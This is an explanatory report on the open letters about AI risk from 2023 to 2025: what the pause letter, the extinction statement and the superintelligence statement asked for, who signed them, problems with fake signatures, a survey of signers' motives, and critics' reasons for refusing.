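# Who signed and who refused the open letters on AI risk, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 superintelligence statement

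## What the three statements asked for and what a signature can show

Two American nonprofits published three open letters about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the pause letter, which called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 FLI published the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo every human at practically any mental task.

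Many of the best-known scientists in the field signed at least one of the three statements, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. People also drew conclusions from missing names. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed. How far such conclusions hold depends on what each statement required signers to accept and why others did not sign.

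### The two organisers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of its five founding members, according to *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from CSER, a research centre he also helped to found. Volunteers ran the institute in its early days. It now has a paid staff who lobby governments, make grants and campaign, and its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Its funding matters because critics of AI warnings often suspect a commercial motive. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FLI traces its endowment to a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. It also says that it takes no donations from AI companies and that donors have no part in its policy positions, apart from Tallinn, who sits on the board.

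The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is younger, founded in 2022 and based in San Francisco. In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it describes itself as a research and field-building nonprofit, meaning that it runs its own safety research and trains and equips other researchers. Its director is the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks.

### The three texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of ..." stronger than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had just released. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking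 of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, among other measures.

Nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) clarified its request in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI said that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors", in effect the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and FLI suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used in a training run. It also conceded that the reforms listed in the letter would take longer than the six-month pause, which was a chance for competitors to start coordinating.

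The letter gave its reasons as a series of questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. It doesn't use the word "extinction", although "replace us" comes close. Its exact date is a little uncertain. FLI's page gives 22 March 2023, while *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. FLI has said that someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended.

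The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of every human being. It is narrower than "existential risk", which also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The statement includes no probability, no mechanism and no request for anyone in particular to act.

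Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Because the statement is so broad, signing it commits the signer to very little. Someone could sign it and continue training larger models.

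The superintelligence statement is nearly as short. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". It also lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security and "even potential human extinction".

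FLI launched this statement on 22 October 2025, although its page of open letters files it under 22 September 2025 and the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, now carries the date 27 March 2026. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the October date, and Fortune covered the "new open letter" that morning, quoting remarks that also appear in the press release.

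A more consequential discrepancy is in the definition of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks in the press release and at "essentially all" in the statement. A prohibition with the looser wording would apply to weaker systems, and therefore sooner. People who signed or refused after reading only the news coverage may have had the looser definition in mind.

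| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser and date | FLI, March 2023 | CAIS, 30 May 2023 | FLI, 22 October 2025 |
| What is asked | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4; write shared safety protocols | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Of whom | All AI labs; governments if the labs fail to act | Nobody named | Nobody named |
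| For how long | At least six months | No period | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| On what grounds | Propaganda, lost jobs, an uncontrolled race, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost liberties, national security, extinction |
| Is extinction named? | No | Yes, as the whole subject | Yes, last in a list |

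The pause letter asked for action within a set period, so anyone could check in September 2023 whether the labs had complied. The extinction statement is a ranking of priorities, and no event could show that a signer had broken faith with it. The superintelligence statement falls somewhere between them, since it demands a policy but does not specify who would enforce it or certify that its conditions had been met. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, read it as an appeal to the leading companies. Governments would more naturally impose a prohibition, but the text names neither governments nor companies as the party that should act.

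Even signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement describe it differently. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* (2025), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, placed it between the two earlier texts because it went further than calling AI risk a priority but did not call for a halt to ordinary AI work now. On that reading, the prohibition would change a great deal in the next few years if superintelligence is near but little if it is still far off, so what a signer was agreeing to give up depended on the signer's own forecast.

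The statements ask for different kinds of things, so a person can accept one and refuse another without contradiction. Someone may think extinction is a real danger but that a six-month pause would do nothing to prevent it. Someone else may want the pause because they worry about propaganda and lost jobs, and find talk of extinction absurd.

### Why publish a list of names

The philosopher Agnes Callard defines an open letter as a document that states and argues for a position and then lists people who endorse it, so that the names help persuade readers. Her definition, from a newspaper essay quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019), fits all three statements. She thinks this is a bad way for philosophers to argue. The extinction statement is a single short sentence with no argument, so it relies entirely on the names to persuade readers.

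CAIS and FLI each wrote that its statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared its concern. The term comes from philosophy and game theory. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students have each heard that the instructor will be late. Each student may think she is the only one who has heard. Once one of them says it aloud, they learn nothing new about the instructor, but none of them can still think she is the only one who knows.

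This matters when speaking up alone is risky. In *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, an extract from his 2025 book on the subject, Pinker describes how people hide an opinion because each wrongly believes that the others don't share it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A conspicuous public event can end it, because the participants see one another taking part.

Hendrycks believed that AI researchers were in such a trap. He told Roose it was a "very common misconception" that only a handful of people in the field were worried, and said that many voiced concern in private. In an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to push for the statement, said that people used to mock him for his views on existential risk. He thought some colleagues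 hesitated because they did not want to seem to be claiming that AI was conscious or magical. Both accounts come from organisers, who had a cause to promote. Still, more than 350 people in the field had signed by the first day, which suggests that more than a handful were worried.

However, a list of signatures only makes it common knowledge that these people were willing to sign the text. It doesn't show whether AI could cause extinction or why they signed. FLI acknowledged soon after the pause letter that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, would have written the 2025 statement differently but signed it anyway to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

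Organisers also shape the list through the wording, since every stronger phrase loses them some signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised a 2026 letter by AI company employees for striking the best available balance between what a letter can say and who would sign it. A long and impressive list is usually evidence of both widespread agreement and skilful drafting.

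The signatures also have to be genuine. In March 2023 pranksters added people to the pause letter who had never signed it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to tighten its checks. CAIS confirmed its signers by email or personal contact. FLI says that for its later letters it uses email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review, and that it labels people "verified" if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared their support. But the total for the superintelligence statement also includes signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, which seemed to involve less checking, according to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post from launch day. The well-known names on these lists are therefore better evidence than the headline totals.

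### Four kinds of absence

A non-signer is anyone whose name is not on a list. A decliner is a non-signer who is known to have refused to sign or has publicly opposed the statement. Most non-signers are not decliners, and the lists do not show which ones are.

A name may be missing from a list because nobody asked that person to sign. CAIS showed its one-sentence statement to a few prominent experts, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. A statement circulated this way reaches people through their contacts. When the list appeared without Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, guessed that the organisers had failed to reach him, that he had not found the time, or that they had avoided him as too controversial,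 but none of them knew. For the two FLI letters, not having been asked becomes a weaker explanation over time, because anyone could sign them online after publication.

Someone who was sent the text and didn't respond may have been undecided, indifferent, bound by an employer's rules or unaware of the email. They may also have, on principle, a policy of not signing. *Philosopher: Do not sign petitions* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) recounts that Callard refused to sign a petition against the deplatforming of philosophers because she signs no petitions at all, not because she disagreed with its premise. If she hadn't published her reasons, her colleagues could easily have taken her for an opponent.

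Others agree with a letter but don't sign because they fear the consequences. Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. If he is right, some of the most prominent people missing from the pause letter agreed with it. But he was an organiser describing private conversations with unnamed people, and executives have good reason to sound sympathetic when talking to a critic. His account shows that such people could exist, but it is weak evidence of how many there were.

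The last kind of non-signer is the person who disagrees, and these people have usually said so in writing. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, publicly attacked the superintelligence statement as counterproductive, so we don't have to guess why he didn't sign.

Even an open refusal is hard to interpret, because a person may refuse over one part of a text, whereas signing in good faith means accepting all of it. The pause letter had many parts a person could object to, such as the GPT-4 threshold, the six-month length, the government moratorium and the picture of a race out of control, so refusing it is weak evidence of whether someone fears AI. The extinction statement had so few parts that a refusal leaves fewer possible reasons, namely doubts about the danger, about how highly the statement ranked it, or about the wisdom of making the statement alongside the other signatories. Mowshowitz,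 for example, declined to sign the pause letter, which he called "deeply flawed", though he was glad at the time that it existed, and two months later he happily signed the extinction statement.

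## The March 2023 pause letter: who signed and what they believed

Few signers of the pause letter had any say in its wording. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote the text after consulting the heads of several AI nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked for their names, so they could only accept or decline the finished text.

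### Who was on the list

In a copy of the list from the first days, the Future of Life Institute put Bengio first and Russell second, ahead of Elon Musk. Bengio is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Other senior AI academics further down the list include Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and John Hopfield, who invented an early type of neural network. Carles Sierra, then president of the European Association for AI, also signed.

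Many of the other professors worked in fields unrelated to AI. The same list includes several astronomers, an Oxford chemist and a specialist in molecular evolution. FLI soon counted over 1,500 professors among the signers, but that count covers all academic fields and is a poor guide to how many AI experts had signed.

Besides Musk, the technology founders who signed included Steve Wozniak of Apple, Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Musk had interests of his own. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and since criticised its turn towards profit (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). His foundation also backed FLI (Hendrix, 2023, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training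 New Systems*).

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, but three research scientists at DeepMind did.

The best-known public intellectual on the list was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the best-known politician was Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate. A former education minister and a former member of the European Parliament also signed. So did Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Harvard political scientist Danielle Allen. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists the philosophers Seth Lazar, James Maclaurin and Huw Price among the signatories.

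Other signatories already worked on preventing AI disasters. Victoria Krakovna, one of the three signatories from DeepMind, had co-founded FLI. David Krueger of Cambridge also signed, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He explained why he signed on the BBC, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

The people at the top of the list were less independent of one another than they appeared. Five of the first twenty signatories had founded FLI or held posts there: Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Krakovna and Emilia Javorsky. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text. About a third of the most visible signatures therefore came from people who had helped produce the letter or worked with those who did. FLI printed the affiliations beside the names, so these ties were not secret.

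### How many people signed

By the night of Tuesday 28 March 2023, the letter had over 1,100 signatures, according to Daily Nous, and Kahn gave the same figure in Fortune the next morning. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, while FLI reported in its own newsletter that over 30,000 people had signed (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*).

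Both figures can be right, because FLI had stopped adding names to the public list while it checked them but kept collecting signatures through its website. A reporter counting the displayed names would have got a much smaller number than an FLI employee counting submissions. This would account for a sixteenfold gap on a single day, but it is an inference, since neither source explains how it reached its total.

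*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of signers by two MIT students, gives the highest signature count, over 50,000 in less than two months. But when the six months of the proposed pause ran out in September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute [FLI], 2023) gave the total as "more than 30,000". FLI's executive director repeated that figure on the letter's first anniversary (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). The online reference site Longterm Wiki records over 33,000, and in 2026 the counter on FLI's page stood at 31,810.

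The most likely explanation for the falling total is that people submitted 50,000 forms and the lower totals include only the names that passed FLI's checks. If so, FLI discarded or never approved more than a third of the submissions. But the students give no source for their number and may have been mistaken. The later drop from over 33,000 to 31,810 would fit continued removal of invalid names, since FLI asks people to write in if someone has added their name in error. Somewhat over 30,000 is the safer figure to quote.

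### The false signatures

Before the official release, fake signatures for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list. Aguirre told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out, but Altman's name appeared again after the release, followed by that of the rapper Ja Rule (Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). When Hendrix looked at the list on 29 March, it still included the film character John Wick, listed as a massage therapist. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the letter and had to tell people that he had not signed it.

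FLI blamed the early leak of the letter's text. In the notice announcing that it had stopped displaying new names, it said it had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top.

The famous signatures have better evidence behind them than FLI's word. Gorrell reported that a Reuters journalist had confirmed Musk's and Mostaque's signatures. Mila, Bengio's own institute, announced that he had signed. Eight prominent signers, including Wozniak, Harari and Russell, gave FLI new statements in September, which they would be unlikely to have done if someone else had added their names as a prank.

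The names further down the list are much weaker evidence. Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, appears twice on the early copy, once near the top and again among the professors. Duplicates and jokes barely change a total of 30,000, but they mean that the total depends on FLI's filters, which outsiders could not check. They did more damage to trust in the list, and several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't believe any of it.

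### Asking the signers

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a spring 2023 course at MIT. They thought that the press had focused on a few celebrities and grouped everyone else under the label "letter supporter". FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before it published the letter, and nobody had asked them what they believed.

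Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find publicly. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with MIT, expecting messages from a fellow member of the university to reach them. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses, or about 26 per cent. They spoke to 21 signers, mostly in late April and early May, and the other respondents answered one of two online forms.

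The longer form's twenty questions covered why people had signed, what they had hoped would come of the letter, what should happen next, and what excited or worried them about AI. Both forms also listed ten statements to rate from 1 to 5. Several were about the letter: whether it reflected the respondent's own thoughts, whether the signers were largely united in their view of AI, whether a moratorium was necessary, and whether one would happen. Others were about AI in general, including whether accidental misalignment (a system pursuing something its makers did not intend) was a greater worry than deliberate misuse.

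The two authors admitted to "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and noted that their method left out everyone who had read the letter and refused to sign. The contributors came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and company heads. But searching for public email addresses favours academics, and the MIT emails skew the sample further. People with mixed feelings may also have been keener to explain themselves than people who agreed with every word. One of those quoted, the retired Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter.

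Every interviewee agreed with the letter to some extent and thought it valuable, but their views otherwise had surprisingly little in common with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another signer, who stayed anonymous, had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he signed because, on average, the letter matched what he believed.

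Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Hindsight may have influenced their answers, because the students called about a month after the letter came out, and it had not stopped anyone by then. But Tegmark, the letter's organiser, similarly told The Guardian in September that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models.

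The finding that drew the most attention was that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". The evidence for this is weaker than the study's wording suggests. The quoted words come from one anonymous contributor, and the study applies them to most of the others without giving a count. Neither form included a direct question about extinction. The closest items were the open question about what made people nervous and the statement on misalignment and misuse. The claim therefore rests on two researchers' careful interpretation of what people chose to mention.

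Vardi told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", but added that he was not saying whether it was coming. He wanted people to deal with the present danger first.

The students later condensed their findings in a magazine for computing professionals. They wrote that many signers had neither expected nor called for a pause and were not "primarily concerned" about existential risk. This claim about priorities is more careful, and it fits the interviews better than a claim about what people could imagine. Other parts of the short version are less careful. The students left out the 143 emails and the admission of bias, and they described the experts as "universally concerned" about lost jobs, though in the longer paper they had written that most interviewees mentioned them. They also omitted the signers' names and quotations, so readers cannot see that one person had rejected nearly the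 whole letter.

Press coverage made a stronger claim than either version. MIT News quotes Will Knight of Wired, who wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That may well be true of the 37 contributors, but it doesn't follow that it is true of the other 30,000 signatories.

### Why they signed

Every signer who contributed believed that AI was moving too fast. Rosman gave the clearest reason. Engineers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it, but with AI he could imagine a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

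Some signers hoped the letter would help AI developers. Many signers worked in technology and did not regard the people at the AI companies as villains. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought companies would not slow down partly because they did not trust their rivals to do the same. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who wanted to delay a product could point to outside pressure. He believed companies had slowed down a little but conceded that no one could know. Perilli found the idea naive because he thought people with a chance to be the first to build human-level AI would not let a group of researchers get in their way.

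Other signers wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Perilli, despite his doubts about the companies, thought nothing else could have won so much attention from regulators and the press. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how quickly the US government was moving, though he expected it to handle things badly. John Edwards, a management professor in Birmingham, was not hopeful about governments, which he thought mostly saw technology as a source of tax.

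Some signatories hoped the letter would reach the public, its broadest audience. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy if it drew attention to the risks and the proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates disliked both the letter's request and its reasons, but signed because the main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

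People who signed for these last two reasons didn't necessarily agree with the text, so the list could grow without any growth in agreement and is not a reliable poll. Baeza-Yates signed partly because of who else had signed, and each famous name made the letter more useful to people who disagreed with its contents. In a remark that Hendrix reprinted, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and one of the most quoted signers, acknowledged that the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right".

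### What they were afraid of

Most of the worries that the students collected arose because developers could see what went into a large model and what came out, but could not explain what happened in between. Winfield called the release of such systems "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Barto made the same complaint, saying that a civil engineer with a new bridge design does not build it and let the public try it.

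From there the fears went in many directions. Struckman and Kupiec sorted them into direct effects of the technology and slower, indirect ones.

| Feared harm | What signers told the students |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | Barto expected propagandists to use AI to manipulate politics. |
| Emotional attachment | Camilo Rojas of MIT worried about chatbots that act as personal coaches, because people form strong bonds with a coach. |
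| Loss of trust | Edwards feared that people would end up believing only what they heard face to face. |
| Crime and war | Rosman expected fraudsters to fake kidnappings with cloned voices; Isola feared an arms race between countries. |
| Lost jobs | Vardi thought that AI would now reach white-collar work; Rosman feared that mass unemployment could turn violent. |
| Exploited workers and cultural dominance | Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poor countries; Perilli did not want one narrow group to decide how a model answers the whole world. |
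| Concentrated power | Reiner thought that a few companies were close to outgrowing the largest nation states. |
| Environmental damage | Winfield objected to building ever larger models during a climate emergency; very few others raised it. |

Several of these rows show early signers who were upset about exploited labour and corporate power, the same issues that critics at the time accused FLI of ignoring in favour of science fiction. These signers had found their own concern in one part of the letter and put up with the rest. They had not necessarily misread it, since its questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before the one about nonhuman minds.

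James Koppel, who trains software engineers, worried about human extinction more than anything else. He thought that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He considered any system stronger than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, and he wanted the pause to be permanent. Perilli also signed the letter, but he told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted regulators to be able to inspect the data and the training.

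Most of the students' interviewees were not the famous signers, who may have been more worried about losing control of AI. In the statements that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered in September 2023, Russell recalled Alan Turing's warning that success in AI would mean the end of human control over the future, and Harari compared AI to an alien fleet on its way to Earth. Wozniak, however, talked mainly about bad actors and accountability. Marcus complained that companies kept their training data secret and that no one had found a way to stop language models from making things up. Only some of the eight who replied mentioned losing control, even though FLI chose whom to ask and published the replies to support its campaign, which would have favoured dramatic answers.

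The list is therefore good evidence that many people, many of them experts, thought AI companies were going too fast. It is also decent evidence that they wanted some regulation, because no signer in the students' sample would have left AI entirely to the market. It offers almost no evidence about extinction in either direction, because some signers feared it and others put it aside. Koppel, who feared it most, understood this and approved. He told the students that the letter's aim had been to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

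## Four reasons for refusing the pause letter

The pause letter's loose wording let doubtful people sign it, but within about two weeks several well-known researchers and the head of OpenAI had publicly criticized it. Some thought it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Others thought the danger was remote and a pause would hold back useful work. Still others thought that it put the pause in the wrong place, or that it asked for far too little.

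### Harms already under way

The first paper the letter cited in support was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote it, refused to support the campaign. Three days after the letter came out, their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) accused FLI of fearmongering and hype. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" was itself harmful, because people who believe there is a mind behind a chatbot trust its answers too readily and hold the machine responsible for what its makers have done.

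Timnit Gebru of the research institute DAIR, the linguist Emily Bender and their two co-authors pointed to particular harms: companies took people's data and exploited workers to build their products, synthetic media reproduced prejudice and made information less reliable, and a few people gained ever more power. The four also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the labs produce. In their view, companies had chosen to race to build bigger models because it was profitable, and regulation could change the direction of that race as well as its speed.

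Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far. In the letter, FLI mentioned propaganda, objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" and asked for liability when AI causes harm. The charge is fair on exploited workers and stolen data, which the letter doesn't cover.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more detailed case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought it had picked a speculative version of each. FLI worried about floods of propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan argued that producing false text had never been the hard part of spreading it. They worried more about people trusting chatbots too much. The news site CNET, for example, used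 an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, FLI asked whether machines should take all the jobs, while Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that companies were already using artists' work without paying for it and that the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. On safety, FLI worried about superhuman minds, but users could already trick almost any existing chatbot into leaking confidential details.

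Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a pause could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, many people knew how to build them, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a laptop. They expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications that developers were connecting to models. A pause in training would not reduce harm from models already in use. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a medical tool and a search engine.

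The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm, and listed efforts it had supported against present harms, including the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that FLI is indifferent to bias or misinformation, but it doesn't address the objection about existing models, since FLI confirmed in the same document that the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

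The reply also leaves open whether warnings about the far future draw attention away from present concerns. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Her claim is about how lawmakers and journalists spend their time, and neither side offered data on this.

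According to Techdirt, Narayanan, one of these critics, called the letter's questions "ridiculous" but also wrote that the long-term concerns were valid, and that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. By 2025 he and Kapoor had taken the broader position that AI was a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and they criticised both utopians and pessimists for treating it as a separate species (Berkman Klein Center (2025)).

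Some researchers objected to FLI's use of their work to support its case. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

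Tegmark replied that by citing people, FLI claimed their support for only one sentence, not the whole letter. But that sentence was about the profound risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Gebru and her co-authors regard the phrase as hype, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the risks don't depend on such intelligence. Both papers are odd sources for that sentence, so Tegmark's defence doesn't quite work. Hendrycks, whose research FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

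### What each side wanted from regulators

The present-harms critics and the signatories both put their policy demands in writing, so the two sets can be checked for conflicts. Two weeks after the letter, Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out seven recommendations. In October, FLI joined the youth movement Encode Justice in asking the US Congress for a federal licensing system that would require developers to get permission before deploying the most capable models (Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023)).

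The replies from Gebru's group and from Kapoor and Narayanan both included proposals. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* followed in August 2023 with a longer programme. Myers West had also commented on licensing after a Senate hearing, in AI Now Institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*.

| Measure | Present-harms critics | Future of Life Institute |
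|---|---|---|
| Labels on synthetic media | Gebru and colleagues wanted people always to know when they encounter it. | Wanted standards for tracing content and laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves. |
| Openness about models | Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose training data and model designs. | Wanted outside audits and certification before release, with disclosure of remaining risks. |
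| Liability | Gebru and colleagues wanted builders to answer for what their systems produce; AI Now Institute wanted no legal immunity for generative AI. | Wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning liability without proof of fault. |
| Workers and artists | AI Snake Oil carried a proposal to tax AI companies and fund the arts. | No proposal in the letter or the recommendations. |
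| Market power | AI Now Institute wanted new antitrust laws and fuller use of existing ones. | Warned about concentrated power but proposed no antitrust measures. |
| Access to computing power | Kapoor and Narayanan thought that containment was unlikely to work. | Wanted access to large amounts to depend on a risk assessment. |
| Licensing | Myers West feared a "superficial checkbox exercise". | Wanted licences, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. |

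A legislature could have passed most of both sides' measures together. Both wanted labels, liability and some way for outsiders to see what companies were building, and nothing in FLI's recommendations conflicted with antitrust law or a tax to support artists.

FLI and its critics disagreed about control of the models themselves. FLI wanted governments to require hidden marks in AI models so that developers could act against people who leaked them. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that alarm about AI would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. They also disagreed about licensing. Myers West expected companies to get their licence and carry on as before, without "any real liability". FLI and Encode Justice partly met this objection, since their proposed licence required independent tests for bias as well as for loss of control,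 and FLI had separately asked for liability. Whether the tests would have been more than a formality depends on the regulator, which did not exist.

Gebru and her co-authors also disagreed with FLI about who should write the rules. In the pause letter, FLI asked "AI labs and independent experts" to write the safety protocols. Gebru and her co-authors distrusted the labs and also many academics, whom they considered financially dependent on Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants, gig workers and content moderators. By October FLI had moved towards their position, and its joint letter with Encode Justice called for civil society and the public to have a central role.

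### Ng and LeCun on slowing research

Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, who helped launch Google Brain and later founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, agreed that bias and concentrated power were real problems. But they were far more enthusiastic about AI than the present-harms critics were, and they wanted more of it. On 7 April 2023 they held an online discussion called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*.

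In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun's main principle was that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he said turned a leader in mathematics and science into a backwater. But he also said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and he accepted that governments might regulate products that endanger the public. By his classification, then, much of what FLI wanted to pause was product development. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread it as a ban on AI research.

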